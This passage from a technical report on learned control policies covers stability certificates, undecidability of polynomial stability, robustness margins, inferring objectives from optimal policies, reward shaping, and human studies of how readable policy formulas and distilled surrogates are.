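The state circles the target, and its distance from the target shrinks by a factor of about 535 over a full turn but can grow 34-fold along the way. The level curves of the Lyapunov function V must bulge outward to allow for this growth. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no polynomial V has such level curves, and they write out a ratio of two polynomials that does. Their example disproves Ahmadi and Parrilo's conjecture that a stable system whose terms all have the same degree always has a polynomial Lyapunov function.

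Problems this close to the target can occur only if the linear terms alone do not make the loop settle. Checking a learned policy's gains can rule them out.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Stability is easy to decide for a linear closed loop dx/dt = Ax, which is asymptotically stable exactly when AᵀP + PA = −I has a positive definite solution P. For cubic systems, Ahmadi proved in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even if all the coefficients have few digits.

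The proof turns a logic puzzle into a differential equation. The puzzle gives groups of three statements and asks whether exactly one statement in each group can be true. Assign a number xᵢ to each statement and form

p = Σ xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² + Σ (sum of the group − 1)²

The first part is zero only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and the second only if every group contains a single 1. So p reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An extra variable raises every term to degree 4. Suppose the state follows the negative gradient of p. If the puzzle has no solution, p is positive everywhere except at the origin, and the state settles there from every starting point. Otherwise, the gradient is also zero at other points, where the state can get stuck. A fast stability test for cubic systems would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

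Ahmadi and Parrilo extend the result to other questions that matter for control, such as whether every trajectory that starts within distance 1 of the target settles, and whether any stabilizing policy exists.

Two results from autumn 2026 are stronger, because they rule out slow programs as well as fast ones. Both concern a question Vladimir Arnold posed in 1976. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) shows that no program can always decide whether small disturbances to a polynomial system stay small. Five variables are enough for this result, although Korda did not try to lower the degree used in the proof. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves that, once there are enough variables, no program can always decide whether a cubic system settles to equilibrium from every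 starting point. AI systems found both proofs, and the proof checker Lean has verified both main theorems.

The proof by Shevchenko and colleagues encodes a computer program in the coefficients of the system, so that the system settles if and only if the program halts. No general method can predict whether a program will halt, so none can predict whether the system will settle. For systems whose terms all have the same degree, a computer can still confirm stability by trying ratios of polynomials of higher and higher degree as certificates. The search eventually succeeds if the system is stable, but it never ends if the system is unstable, and no formula gives the point at which to give up.

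Clipping can make the question undecidable even when everything else is linear. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, study

xₜ₊₁ = clip(Axₜ)

where the clipping limits each variable to the range from −1 to 1. This is what a clipped linear policy produces on about the simplest machine possible, one in which each actuator directly sets the next value of one state variable. No program can decide for every matrix A of rational numbers whether the state always converges to zero. The theorem applies to systems in discrete time with no limit on the number of variables. If A is symmetric, the question becomes decidable again, and for small disturbances it is enough to check the eigenvalues of A.

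Blondel and colleagues also show that some of these systems have no repeating cycle but still fail to settle. A tester who looks for cycles in simulations would miss the problem.

These theorems all concern methods that must work for every system in a class. They don't rule out a proof for a particular system, and the proof for the cart took only a few lines of algebra. Shevchenko and colleagues don't calculate how many variables their theorem requires, but they expect the number to be very large. The case of three variables with terms of degree 3 is still open.

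### Two coefficients and no forecast

Even when a formula is short and its behaviour is easy to bound, the behaviour may be impossible to predict in practice. Take the scalar system from the linear tests, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, with the policy u = 3x − 4x². The closed loop is

xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ)

which is the *logistic map*, a standard example of chaos. Write x as sin²φ, and each step simply doubles the angle φ. An error in φ therefore doubles as well. An error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range within about 20 steps, and a forecast of the hundredth step requires the starting state to about 30 decimal places. Anyone can work out the next push in a few seconds, but nobody can say from ordinary measurements where the state will be a hundred steps later.

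A certificate still proves that a state starting between 0 and 1 stays there forever. The quantity x(1 − x) is nonnegative exactly when x is in this range, and each step of the loop multiplies it by 4(1 − 2x)², which is a square and therefore never negative. This policy would be provably safe if staying in that range were the only requirement.

Training with a quadratic cost would not produce this policy, because the term 3x pushes the state away from zero. A learned polynomial could still behave like this with a different objective, or with too large a gain in a sampled system, and a reader who looked only at single actions would not see the problem in its short formula.

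### Optimal controllers with and without a margin

A controller can be optimal for its model and still fail if the model is slightly wrong. The linear-quadratic regulator is an exception, provided that it measures the full state and acts in continuous time. Suppose that the actuators deliver κ times the push u that the regulator requests. Its value function V = ½xᵀPx then changes at the rate

V̇ = −½xᵀQx − (κ − ½)uᵀRu

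which is not positive for any κ of at least ½. The value function thus doubles as a Lyapunov function, and the loop still settles if the actuators are half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger. With a single actuator, there is also a guaranteed *phase margin* of 60 degrees, which measures how much lag the loop tolerates. For the double integrator with policy u = −x − 1.732v, this allows a delay of about 0.7 seconds.

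Sampling removes part of the guarantee. In the scalar problem xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, the optimal gain of 0.618 makes the state diverge if the actuator is more than 3.24 times as strong as expected. In a nonlinear system, a weaker actuator can shrink the region of attraction. For dx/dt = x³ + κu with u = −x, the remainder of the earlier certificate becomes 2x²(κ − r). At half the expected actuator strength, the state converges to zero only if it starts within 0.71 of zero, instead of within 1.

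The guarantee no longer holds when the controller has only noisy, partial measurements. The optimal design then applies the regulator's usual gain to filtered estimates of the state, as it does for the randomly disturbed mass on a spring. In 1978 John Doyle showed in a short paper that this design has no guaranteed margins.

His counterexample has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u

Of the two states, x₁ and x₂, only x₁ has a sensor. The cost is 60(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the random disturbances are 60 times as intense as the sensor noise. The optimal controller is u = −10(x₁ + x₂), with filtered estimates in place of the two states. If it could use the true states, the loop would be stable for any actuator more than a fifth as strong as expected. With the estimates, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1% stronger than expected. Increasing both 60s enough makes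 this 1% margin arbitrarily small.

A learned controller that reproduced this optimum exactly would have the same weakness. Most policies for real machines also work from partial measurements, so matching an optimal controller does not remove the need to test how the loop responds to model errors.

### Proofs about neural networks

Polynomial policies were once clearly easier to verify, but programs can now prove useful facts about network policies too. One approach starts from a small box containing every state that the sensor reading might represent. The program passes the whole box through the network, replacing each nonlinear function with a straight line plus a band of error, and obtains a set that contains every possible action. It then uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If these sets never touch an obstacle, the policy is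 safe for the period they cover. However, the error bands accumulate, and the sets can become so large that the program can't prove anything.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) therefore penalize the size of these sets during training. Their policies have two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. The table shows how long four verification programs took on a task of steering past an obstacle.

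| Program | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 s |

Across the tasks, the programs could verify the new policies for sensor errors up to nine times as large. The faster of the two versions took a little under twice as long to train. It also made the policies more cautious, and a simulated drone reached its target height more slowly. Wendl and colleagues add that current programs cannot handle the detailed physics simulators common in reinforcement learning.

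These proofs cover only a limited time. To show that a loop settles permanently, researchers train a second network as a Lyapunov function, V. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a common procedure in which a verifier searches for states where V does not decrease, and training continues with those states added to the data. Building the verifier's bounds into training instead produced a drone model that was five times faster to verify.

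Near the target, V and its rate of change are both almost zero, which makes the inequality hard to check numerically. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) therefore splits the proof. A solver shows that V falls everywhere in the set V ≤ c outside a small ball, and a separate local argument covers the ball. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) finds the largest provable level of V by bisection. The systems are still fairly small, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional ones to future work.

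A proof may also apply only to an approximation of the system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test in which programs must verify a Lyapunov function for a drone moving in a vertical plane. The test simplifies the problem by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof for that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

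Polynomial proofs often need a similar adjustment. A pendulum's equations contain sin θ and cos θ, which are not polynomials in θ, but two new variables, S and C, can replace them exactly under the condition S² + C² = 1. A tanh around the policy, as in Botteghi and Fasel's formulas, needs an approximation with an error bound.

When the system is small and polynomial, the sum-of-squares certificate is a formula that anyone can check by multiplying out the squares, without trusting the program that found it. Networks lack this advantage. Size is a more serious obstacle. The simulator for Botteghi and Fasel's flame-front problem has 64 state variables. A cubic policy's formula for each actuator fits on one line, but even with a quadratic V and the tanh removed, the policy would lead to a semidefinite program with about 814,000 linear equations, far more than standard solvers can handle.

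## What a match says about the objective

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the objective because they had written the reward themselves. Someone who has only the finished policy must infer the objective from it. If the policy's formula equals a known optimum, that suggests, but does not prove, that the policy was trained to minimize the corresponding cost.

Calling a policy optimal is uninformative unless the cost is restricted. Any policy u = π(x), however bad, is optimal for the cost (u − π(x))², which penalizes only departures from that policy. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) classes such solutions as "mathematical artifacts".

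### Kalman's inverse problem

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba asked which costs lead to a given policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked the narrower question of which linear policies are optimal for some quadratic cost.

For the frictionless cart, the answer takes three lines. Let the policy be u = −k₁x − k₂v and the cost αx² + βv² + u², with unknown weights α and β. As before, write V = ½(ax² + 2bxv + cv²), so that the optimal action is −(bx + cv). The policy is therefore optimal only if b = k₁ and c = k₂, and the Riccati equation then gives

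α = k₁²,  β = k₂² − 2k₁,  a = k₁k₂

The policy u = −x − 1.732v gives weights of 1 on x² and 1 on v², which match the cost it was derived from. The policy u = −x − v also brings the cart to rest at the mark, but it gives weights of 1 and −1, so it is not optimal for any cost of this kind with nonnegative weights. A weight of −1 on v² would make the cost lower when the cart moves faster. The first policy in this report, u = −0.8x − 1.2v, is also not optimal for any cost of this kind with nonnegative weights (ignoring its clipping and sampling), because its weight on v² is 1.44 − 1.6 = −0.16.

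The condition k₂² ≥ 2k₁ sets a minimum amount of braking. A cart released at rest under a policy that just meets it overshoots the target by about 4% of the starting distance. Under u = −x − v, the cart overshoots by 16%, so a single run is enough to reject this policy.

Kalman's general test uses disturbances. Suppose that a gust pushes on the cart with a force that varies as a sine wave, and compare this force with the net force on the cart once the policy has responded. The ratio of the two is the size of the *return difference*. Kalman proved that a stable policy is optimal exactly when this ratio is at least 1 at every frequency. For the cart, its square is

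1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. At high frequencies the middle term outweighs the last one, so it must not be negative. For u = −x − v the ratio falls to 0.87 near ω = 1.41, where the policy makes the net force 15% larger than the gust.

With more states and actions, a computer can search for suitable matrices Q and R. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) fits a policy to examples under the constraint that such matrices exist, which guarantees that the policy has the stability and robustness of a regulator.

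A narrow failure of the test means little, because rounding the gains can cause one. The cost x² + 0.1u² has no velocity term, so its optimal policy lies exactly on the boundary between passing and failing. Rounding that policy's gains to 3.16 and 2.51 gives a velocity weight of −0.02.

### Different costs with the same policy

Passing the test does not identify the cost. Add a cross term 2qxv to the cart's cost. Since v is the rate of change of x, the term is the rate of change of qx², and over a run that ends at the mark it adds up to

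∫ 2qxv dt = −qx₀²

where x₀ is the starting position. Every policy that reaches the mark gets the same adjustment, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the Riccati equation, a becomes k₁k₂ − q, but the gains depend only on b and c. Multiplying the whole cost by a positive number also leaves them unchanged.

With q = 1 the cost becomes (x + v)² + u², and with q = −1 it becomes (x − v)² + u². The state term in the first cost is zero when the cart approaches the mark at a speed equal to its distance from it, while the state term in the second is zero when the cart moves away at that speed. The policy u = −x − 1.732v is optimal for both, even though the objectives seem opposite.

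Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, show that linear systems with fewer independent actions than states always have this freedom. For any symmetric matrix S with SB = 0, adding AᵀS + SA to Q changes the total cost by an amount that depends only on the starting state, provided that any cost on the final state is adjusted to match. The cart's cross term comes from the S with q in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Larger systems can have many more such terms. For a system the size of Corbin and Kramer's phase-separation model, with 129 states and three actuators, Q has 8,385 independent entries. Even if R is known, a perfectly measured linear gain leaves 8,001 dimensions of Q undetermined.

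### Reward shaping

Reinforcement learning uses the same freedom deliberately. When rewards are rare, as on Mountain Car, a designer may add bonuses for progress to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the optimal policy. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

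to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In the discounted sum over a run, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the starting potential remains, apart from a final term that vanishes in a long discounted run. The cart's cross term is the continuous, undiscounted version, with Φ = −qx² up to a constant factor.

Other kinds of bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. If the cart earned a point for each metre it moved towards the mark and lost nothing for moving away, it could collect points forever by rolling back and forth. Shaping would subtract points when the cart moved away.

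Even observing the learning process may not show whether the rewards were shaped. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a program learning action values from shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that learns from the original rewards but starts with different estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, an observer could not distinguish the two programs by their behavior.

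Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than shaping and positive scaling may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the system. In a particular system, though, many other changes leave the optimal policy the same. Mountain Car gives a reward of 100 points for reaching the flag, and the best run from x = −0.5 incurs an effort penalty of about 0.36 points. A reward of 1 point or 1,000 would lead to the same best run. The difference would matter only in a new situation. For example, if the hill were steeper and climbing it incurred a penalty of 5 points, a car trained with the 1-point reward would do best to stay where it was.

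### How much a policy can reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much different kinds of data reveal about the reward. A perfectly optimal policy shows which actions are best but not by how much, so the rewards of the other actions can vary widely, as with the flag's prize. A policy that chooses worse actions less often, according to how much worse they are, reveals more, because it determines the reward up to shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. Most polynomial policies choose a single action once the training noise is off, so they are the less informative kind.

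Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the more informative kind. They consider policies trained with a bonus of weight λ for varied actions, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Pick any function v(s) as the value function. Then exactly one reward is consistent with both v and the policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v at the next state)

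The policy does not determine v. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers, and the policy fixes 40 of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch tested such a case on a computer, starting from six random guesses. The rewards they found reproduced the policy almost exactly but did not match the true reward.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this ambiguity to work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied how to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability results from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as a cart's position and the force applied to it.

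### Data that narrow the set

A second policy, trained on the same reward with a different discount, can resolve much of the ambiguity. In the cart problem, let a cost incurred t seconds into the run count only e^(−t/2) as much. The cross term no longer cancels completely. What remains acts like an extra weight of q/2 on x², and the three costs now have different optimal policies:

| Cost | Optimal policy without discounting | Optimal policy with discounting |
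|---|---|---|
| x² + v² + u² | −x − 1.73v | −0.65x − 1.29v |
| (x + v)² + u² | −x − 1.73v | −0.84x − 1.40v |
| (x − v)² + u² | −x − 1.73v | −0.41x − 1.12v |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found the same in their 10-state example. Their first policy used a discount factor of 0.95. When they added one that was optimal for a factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six guesses. They also prove that two discount factors are always enough for a class of one-dimensional linear-quadratic problems. In those problems, the overall scale of the reward can be inferred from the randomness of the actions, but not from a deterministic policy.

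Changing the dynamics can also help, but only if the change affects the ambiguity. Making the cart heavier or attaching a spring to it would give no information about q, because v would still be the rate of change of x and the cross term would still cancel. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state the general condition as a system of linear equations, which an experimenter could check before starting a second training run.

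Runs with a fixed end time provide more information because the optimal gains change as the end approaches. Yu and Ni use this change to recover both the dynamics and the cost. They have to assume that the terminal cost matrix is a known multiple of Q, because otherwise a suitable choice of that matrix could again hide the cross term.

Comparisons between runs constrain the reward more than optimal behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who compares short stretches of behaviour and errs more often when the returns are close. With unlimited data, the error rates determine the reward of every possible transition. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how outside knowledge can also help, with a result that identifies the reward exactly if some known policy has zero expected reward in every state.

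### Reading a match

A match between a learned policy and a known optimal controller shows that the policy is consistent with a particular cost, on a particular model, in the states where the two were compared. It does not show how the policy would act in other states or what the same training would produce on another machine.

How precisely it supports that cost depends on how the match was measured. In the scalar problem xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with cost wx² + u², a gain k between 0 and 1 is optimal for

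w = k²/(1 − k)

The true weight was 1, and every gain from 0.548 to 0.693 had a regret of at most 1%. Those gains are exactly optimal for weights from 0.66 to 1.56, so a policy with 1% regret could be optimal for an objective that weights position about a third less or about 50% more than the true one. Discounting adds to the uncertainty, because the gain of 0.588, which was optimal for w = 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, is also optimal for w = 0.84 with no discounting.

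A cost like (x − v)² + u² is arguably one that nobody would use to train a cart. If the cost is known to have the form αx² + βv² + u², a match is good evidence about the objective, because the two gains determine both weights. For example, gains of 1.00 and 1.73, each measured to within 0.05, put the position weight α between 0.90 and 1.10 and the velocity weight β between about 0.7 and 1.3.

The reply is sound, but the policy cannot show that the family is the right one. That has to come from the training code or the people who wrote it. Some common assumptions are also stronger than they seem. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* that most studies fix the scale by setting R to the identity matrix. With one actuator this only sets a unit, but with several it also assumes that the objective penalizes effort equally in each.

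Even in a family of objectives with one unknown parameter, some policies narrow down that parameter much more than others. Pauwels and colleagues consider a point that moves to a target at a speed s of at most 1, with a cost of 1 + ½αs² per unit of time. The cost per unit of distance is then 1/s + ½αs, which is lowest at s = √(2/α) if the speed limit is ignored. If the point moves at speed 0.5, α must be 8. If it moves at full speed, we can conclude only that α is between 0 and 2, because full speed is optimal for every α in that range. A clipped policy that spends most of its time at its limit likewise gives little information about the objective.

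Even a narrow family of cost functions can become ambiguous when it has more unknowns. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that plan a short way ahead, as MPC does. Suppose the quadratic weights are known but the cost may also contain linear terms in the state and action. The policy's constant term then provides fewer equations than there are unknowns, and none of the linear coefficients can be recovered individually.

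### Reading a mismatch

Suppose training was meant to minimize x² + v² + u² on the frictionless cart and returned u = −x − v. At least three things could explain this result.

The program may have used a different cost. This policy is exactly optimal for x² − v² + u² among policies that bring the cart to rest at the mark, so a sign error in the velocity term would explain the result. Training may also have stopped too early. From rest, the policy's cost is 15% above the optimum, so further training should have improved it. The model of the cart may also be wrong. If the real cart has friction, with dv/dt = u − v, the optimal policy for the intended cost is exactly u = −x − v, because friction does part of the braking. In that case, training found the optimal policy and the comparison used the wrong formula.

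Simple experiments can distinguish these explanations, though the formula alone is not enough. Letting the cart coast would show whether it has friction, and resuming training would show whether the velocity gain rises towards 1.732.

The objective is harder to infer from the motion alone, because u = −x on the cart with friction produces the same motion as u = −x − v on the frictionless one. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that long-run motion alone generally does not determine the parameters of the system and its controller. Even partial measurements of the control signal help determine them.

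For nonlinear systems, a fourth explanation is that the optimum is not a polynomial. The fitted cubic u = −0.55x − 1.88x³ closely imitates the optimal policy for dx/dt = x³ + u with cost x² + u². Working backwards through the HJB equation, one finds that among policies that bring the state to zero, the cubic is exactly optimal for a different charge on the state:

0.30x² + 0.97x⁴ − 0.23x⁶

At x = 1 this is close to the true value of 1, but at x = 2 it is 2.3 instead of 4. Someone who assumed the cubic policy was exactly optimal would infer a position weight of 0.30 near the target, less than a third of the true weight, even though the policy's total cost from x = 2 is only about 0.2% above the optimum.

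## Whether people can read and use the formulas

Readers can infer an objective from a policy's gains only if they understand what the gains do. Writing the policy as a formula doesn't guarantee that they will, and tests of how well people read formulas have had mixed results so far.

### What "readable" can mean

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates three properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can grasp all of it at once, *decomposable* if each part makes sense by itself, and *algorithmically transparent* if we understand the training algorithm that produced it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes simulatability more concretely, as a person's ability to inspect the whole model and calculate its output for a given input.

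A person can easily calculate the three-term cart policy u = −0.8x − 1.2v + 0.1x³ by hand, since each push takes five multiplications and two additions. A full cubic in nine variables, like those in Botteghi and Fasel's flame-front problem, has 220 terms, and evaluating it term by term takes 594 multiplications and 219 additions. At ten seconds per operation, the first formula takes a little over a minute and the second takes two and a quarter hours. If one operation in a hundred goes wrong, a person gets the first right 93% of the time and the second about once in 3,500 attempts.

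Decomposability fails more gradually. In the three-term policy, the coefficient of v gives the strength of the braking at every state. In the full cubic, each input appears in 55 of the 220 terms, and the effect of a small rise in one input is a 55-term quadratic in all nine inputs. Each term still has a meaning, but a reader can't tell from any single term how an input affects the policy's output. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that the inputs must also be easy to interpret.

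Algorithmic transparency has little to do with length. When a linear policy learns a linear-quadratic problem, there is one best gain, and a theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches it under stated conditions. No such theorem covers a cubic trained with a neural critic on a chaotic equation, whether it ends up with three terms or 220. (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the term differently, for models whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any network with public weights would qualify.)

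The 2019 survey treats every simulatable model as having the other two properties as well. This seems too broad, because the two-unit network that reproduces the cart's linear policy takes only a few operations to evaluate, but the policy's gains are hard to see in it.

### Measuring without people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements that a computer can make. They examined about 40,000 policies of four kinds: linear policies, decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no comparisons), oblique trees (decision trees whose comparisons can combine variables) and ReLU networks. The tasks included Mountain Car, LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft softly) and the video game Pong.

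Each policy was written as a Python program with every operation spelled out, so that hundreds of multiplications could not be condensed into a single matrix product. The program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action were then measured as proxies for simulatability, on the assumption that a longer or slower program is also harder for a person to work through.

Proxies such as speed and size can rank the same policies differently. Trees were the fastest, but networks were sometimes smaller. A tree ten levels deep can contain 1,023 comparisons, but choosing any one action takes only ten of them. A person could follow those ten in a minute without understanding the whole tree. With a polynomial, they would have to work through every term for each action.

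Kohler and colleagues found that no kind of policy had the best trade-off between readability and performance on every task. A network had the best trade-off on LunarLander, and a tree had the best on Pong. They did not test polynomials, but counting operations gives a rough idea of how they would compare. With nine inputs, a network with two layers of four units needs 56 multiplications, about a tenth as many as the full cubic. Botteghi and Fasel's six-term formula for the fourth actuator needs 13 multiplications.

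These measurements led to much the same conclusions as earlier studies with human participants, which somewhat supports using them to compare broad kinds of policy. But Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants, so we don't know whether halving a program's size also halves the effort of understanding it.

### What people do with a visible formula

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people with multiple-choice questions about formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, which tests simulatability. Others asked how the formula behaves as one variable varies over an interval, which tests decomposability.

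Someone who does well on the first kind of question can still get the second kind wrong. An example of the second kind is whether the three-term policy, with the cart at rest, pushes harder towards the mark as the cart's distance from it rises from zero to two metres. The push is strongest at about 1.63 metres and weakens beyond that, but a person could calculate every push correctly without noticing this. Neither kind of question covers the closed loop, which can be chaotic even when the formula has only two coefficients.

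In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied whether a readable formula helps people make decisions. In four experiments, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers matched the models' predictions, so mainly the presentation varied.

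As expected, the visible two-feature model was the easiest to simulate, but participants who saw it followed its predictions no more closely than participants who had the hidden eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were more accurate than the participants' adjusted ones.

The more surprising result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction is far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not.

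The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The results for the visible eight-feature model fit this explanation, since people in the first two experiments did worst with it, even when they only had to guess its prediction.

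Pricing apartments is very different from supervising a machine, and the participants were not engineers. Still, the experiments suggest that an alarm for unusual states would help an operator watching a controller more than a formula on the screen would. An engineer who has time to study the formula in advance can make better use of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments after noticing from the model's coefficients how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Studying the cart policy's formula in a similar way showed that the policy pushes the wrong way beyond 2.83 metres.

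Two newer, small studies tested people on policies that choose actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) recruited 50 people. In both studies, participants used a decision tree to work out the next move in the video game Ms. Pac-Man for four game states, then rated their trust in the tree. This was a fairly easy test because participants only had to compare a few supplied numbers with thresholds. Neither study asked them to work out an action from a formula.

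The four questions in *ReShap* also don't match its printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in the earlier paper's tree, but the printed tree starts with feature 13, so nobody could answer the questions from it. *ReShap* cuts its printed trees to three levels for legibility but reports scores for the full trees, so readers see a simpler policy than the one that played the game.

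### Formulas fitted to a trained network

Both of those trees are *surrogates*, simple policies that imitate a trained network. Making one is called *distillation*. A surrogate can also be a formula. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced SILVER, a method that produces linear formulas.

SILVER starts from *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for an action among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected action when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which one could reveal the inputs. SILVER groups states with similar Shapley values, finds states on the border between groups and fits a linear equation to that border. For a pole on a cart that the policy can only push left or right, one resulting rule is to push right when

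0.193x + 0.523ẋ + θ + θ̇ > 0.0014

and left otherwise. Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and dots mark rates of change.

All three of SILVER's rules for this task scored the maximum of 500 in tests over ten episodes. The rule above weights the pole's angle and its rate of change equally. Qian, Guo and Zhao derived a linear rule from a network trained with the same algorithm, PPO. Their rule weights the angle 6.5 times as heavily as the rate, yet they report comparable performance. Many different linear rules evidently balance the pole, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a rule's coefficients reflect how the network works.

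On Mountain Car, SILVER's rule for the PPO network is to push left when 0.35x − v > 0.3 and right otherwise. The usual simulator limits the speed to 0.07, so the condition can hold only if x is above 0.65, which is beyond the flag. Taken literally, the rule always pushes right, and the car's engine is too weak for that to work. But Li and colleagues report that this rule did better than the original network. The numbers probably refer to rescaled inputs, or there is a misprint. The rule for a second network, trained with the algorithm A2C, has the same problem. Even a short formula with two variables can't be understood without knowing how the inputs were scaled.

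*ReShap* extends the approach to tasks with more inputs and actions. For video games, a network first condenses the screen images into 16 numbers that have no names. The linear formula for one Ms. Pac-Man policy uses 12 of them and begins

f = 5.68 + 0.764x₁ + 0.557x₂ − 0.170x₄ − 0.419x₆ + …

Rounding f to the nearest whole number gives the number of the chosen action. Anyone who has the 16 inputs can do this calculation, but a picture of the maze isn't enough, because a network produces the inputs. Knowing that x₁ has a positive coefficient doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what x₁ is. The formula for RoadRunner, another game, uses all 16 inputs.

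LunarLander has eight inputs with physical meanings, so its formula looks much better:

f = 1.81 − 0.0252x − 0.575y − 0.676vₓ − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.536c_L − 1.12c_R

The inputs are position, velocity, angle θ, rate of rotation ω, and whether each leg touches the ground. Action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. In one of the paper's examples, the craft descends at a speed of 0.17, f is 2.02 and the main engine fires. If the speed of descent is raised to 0.6 and the other inputs stay the same, f rises to 3.18, so the craft switches off its main engine and fires the right one, even though it needs to brake more than before.

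The formula treats the action numbers as quantities, but they are only labels. Qian and colleagues themselves call this kind of regression ill-posed, and its returns were poor. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the return of the PPO network it imitates.

| Task | Inputs | Linear formula | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 16, unnamed | 64.3% | 74.1% | about 100% |
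| RoadRunner | 16, unnamed | about 0% | 107.0% | 102.7% |
| LunarLander | 8, physical | −258.1% | 99.1% | 81.8% |

Logistic regression computes a separate linear formula for each action and picks the action with the highest result. This solves the labelling problem, but people have much more to read, up to 306 numbers for RoadRunner's 18 actions and 16 inputs. A coefficient also means little by itself, because adding the same expression to every formula can change the coefficients without changing the chosen action.

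Sometimes a surrogate is informative at a glance. For a Ms. Pac-Man policy trained with A2C, the linear formula is f = 8, because the network chose action 8 in every state it visited.

### What a surrogate tells us about the network

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes the most common kind of explanation as a separate model that should replicate *most* of a black box's behaviour. If engineers replace the network with this surrogate, the surrogate's formula describes the controller in use. If they keep the network, they need some guarantee of how closely the surrogate matches it.

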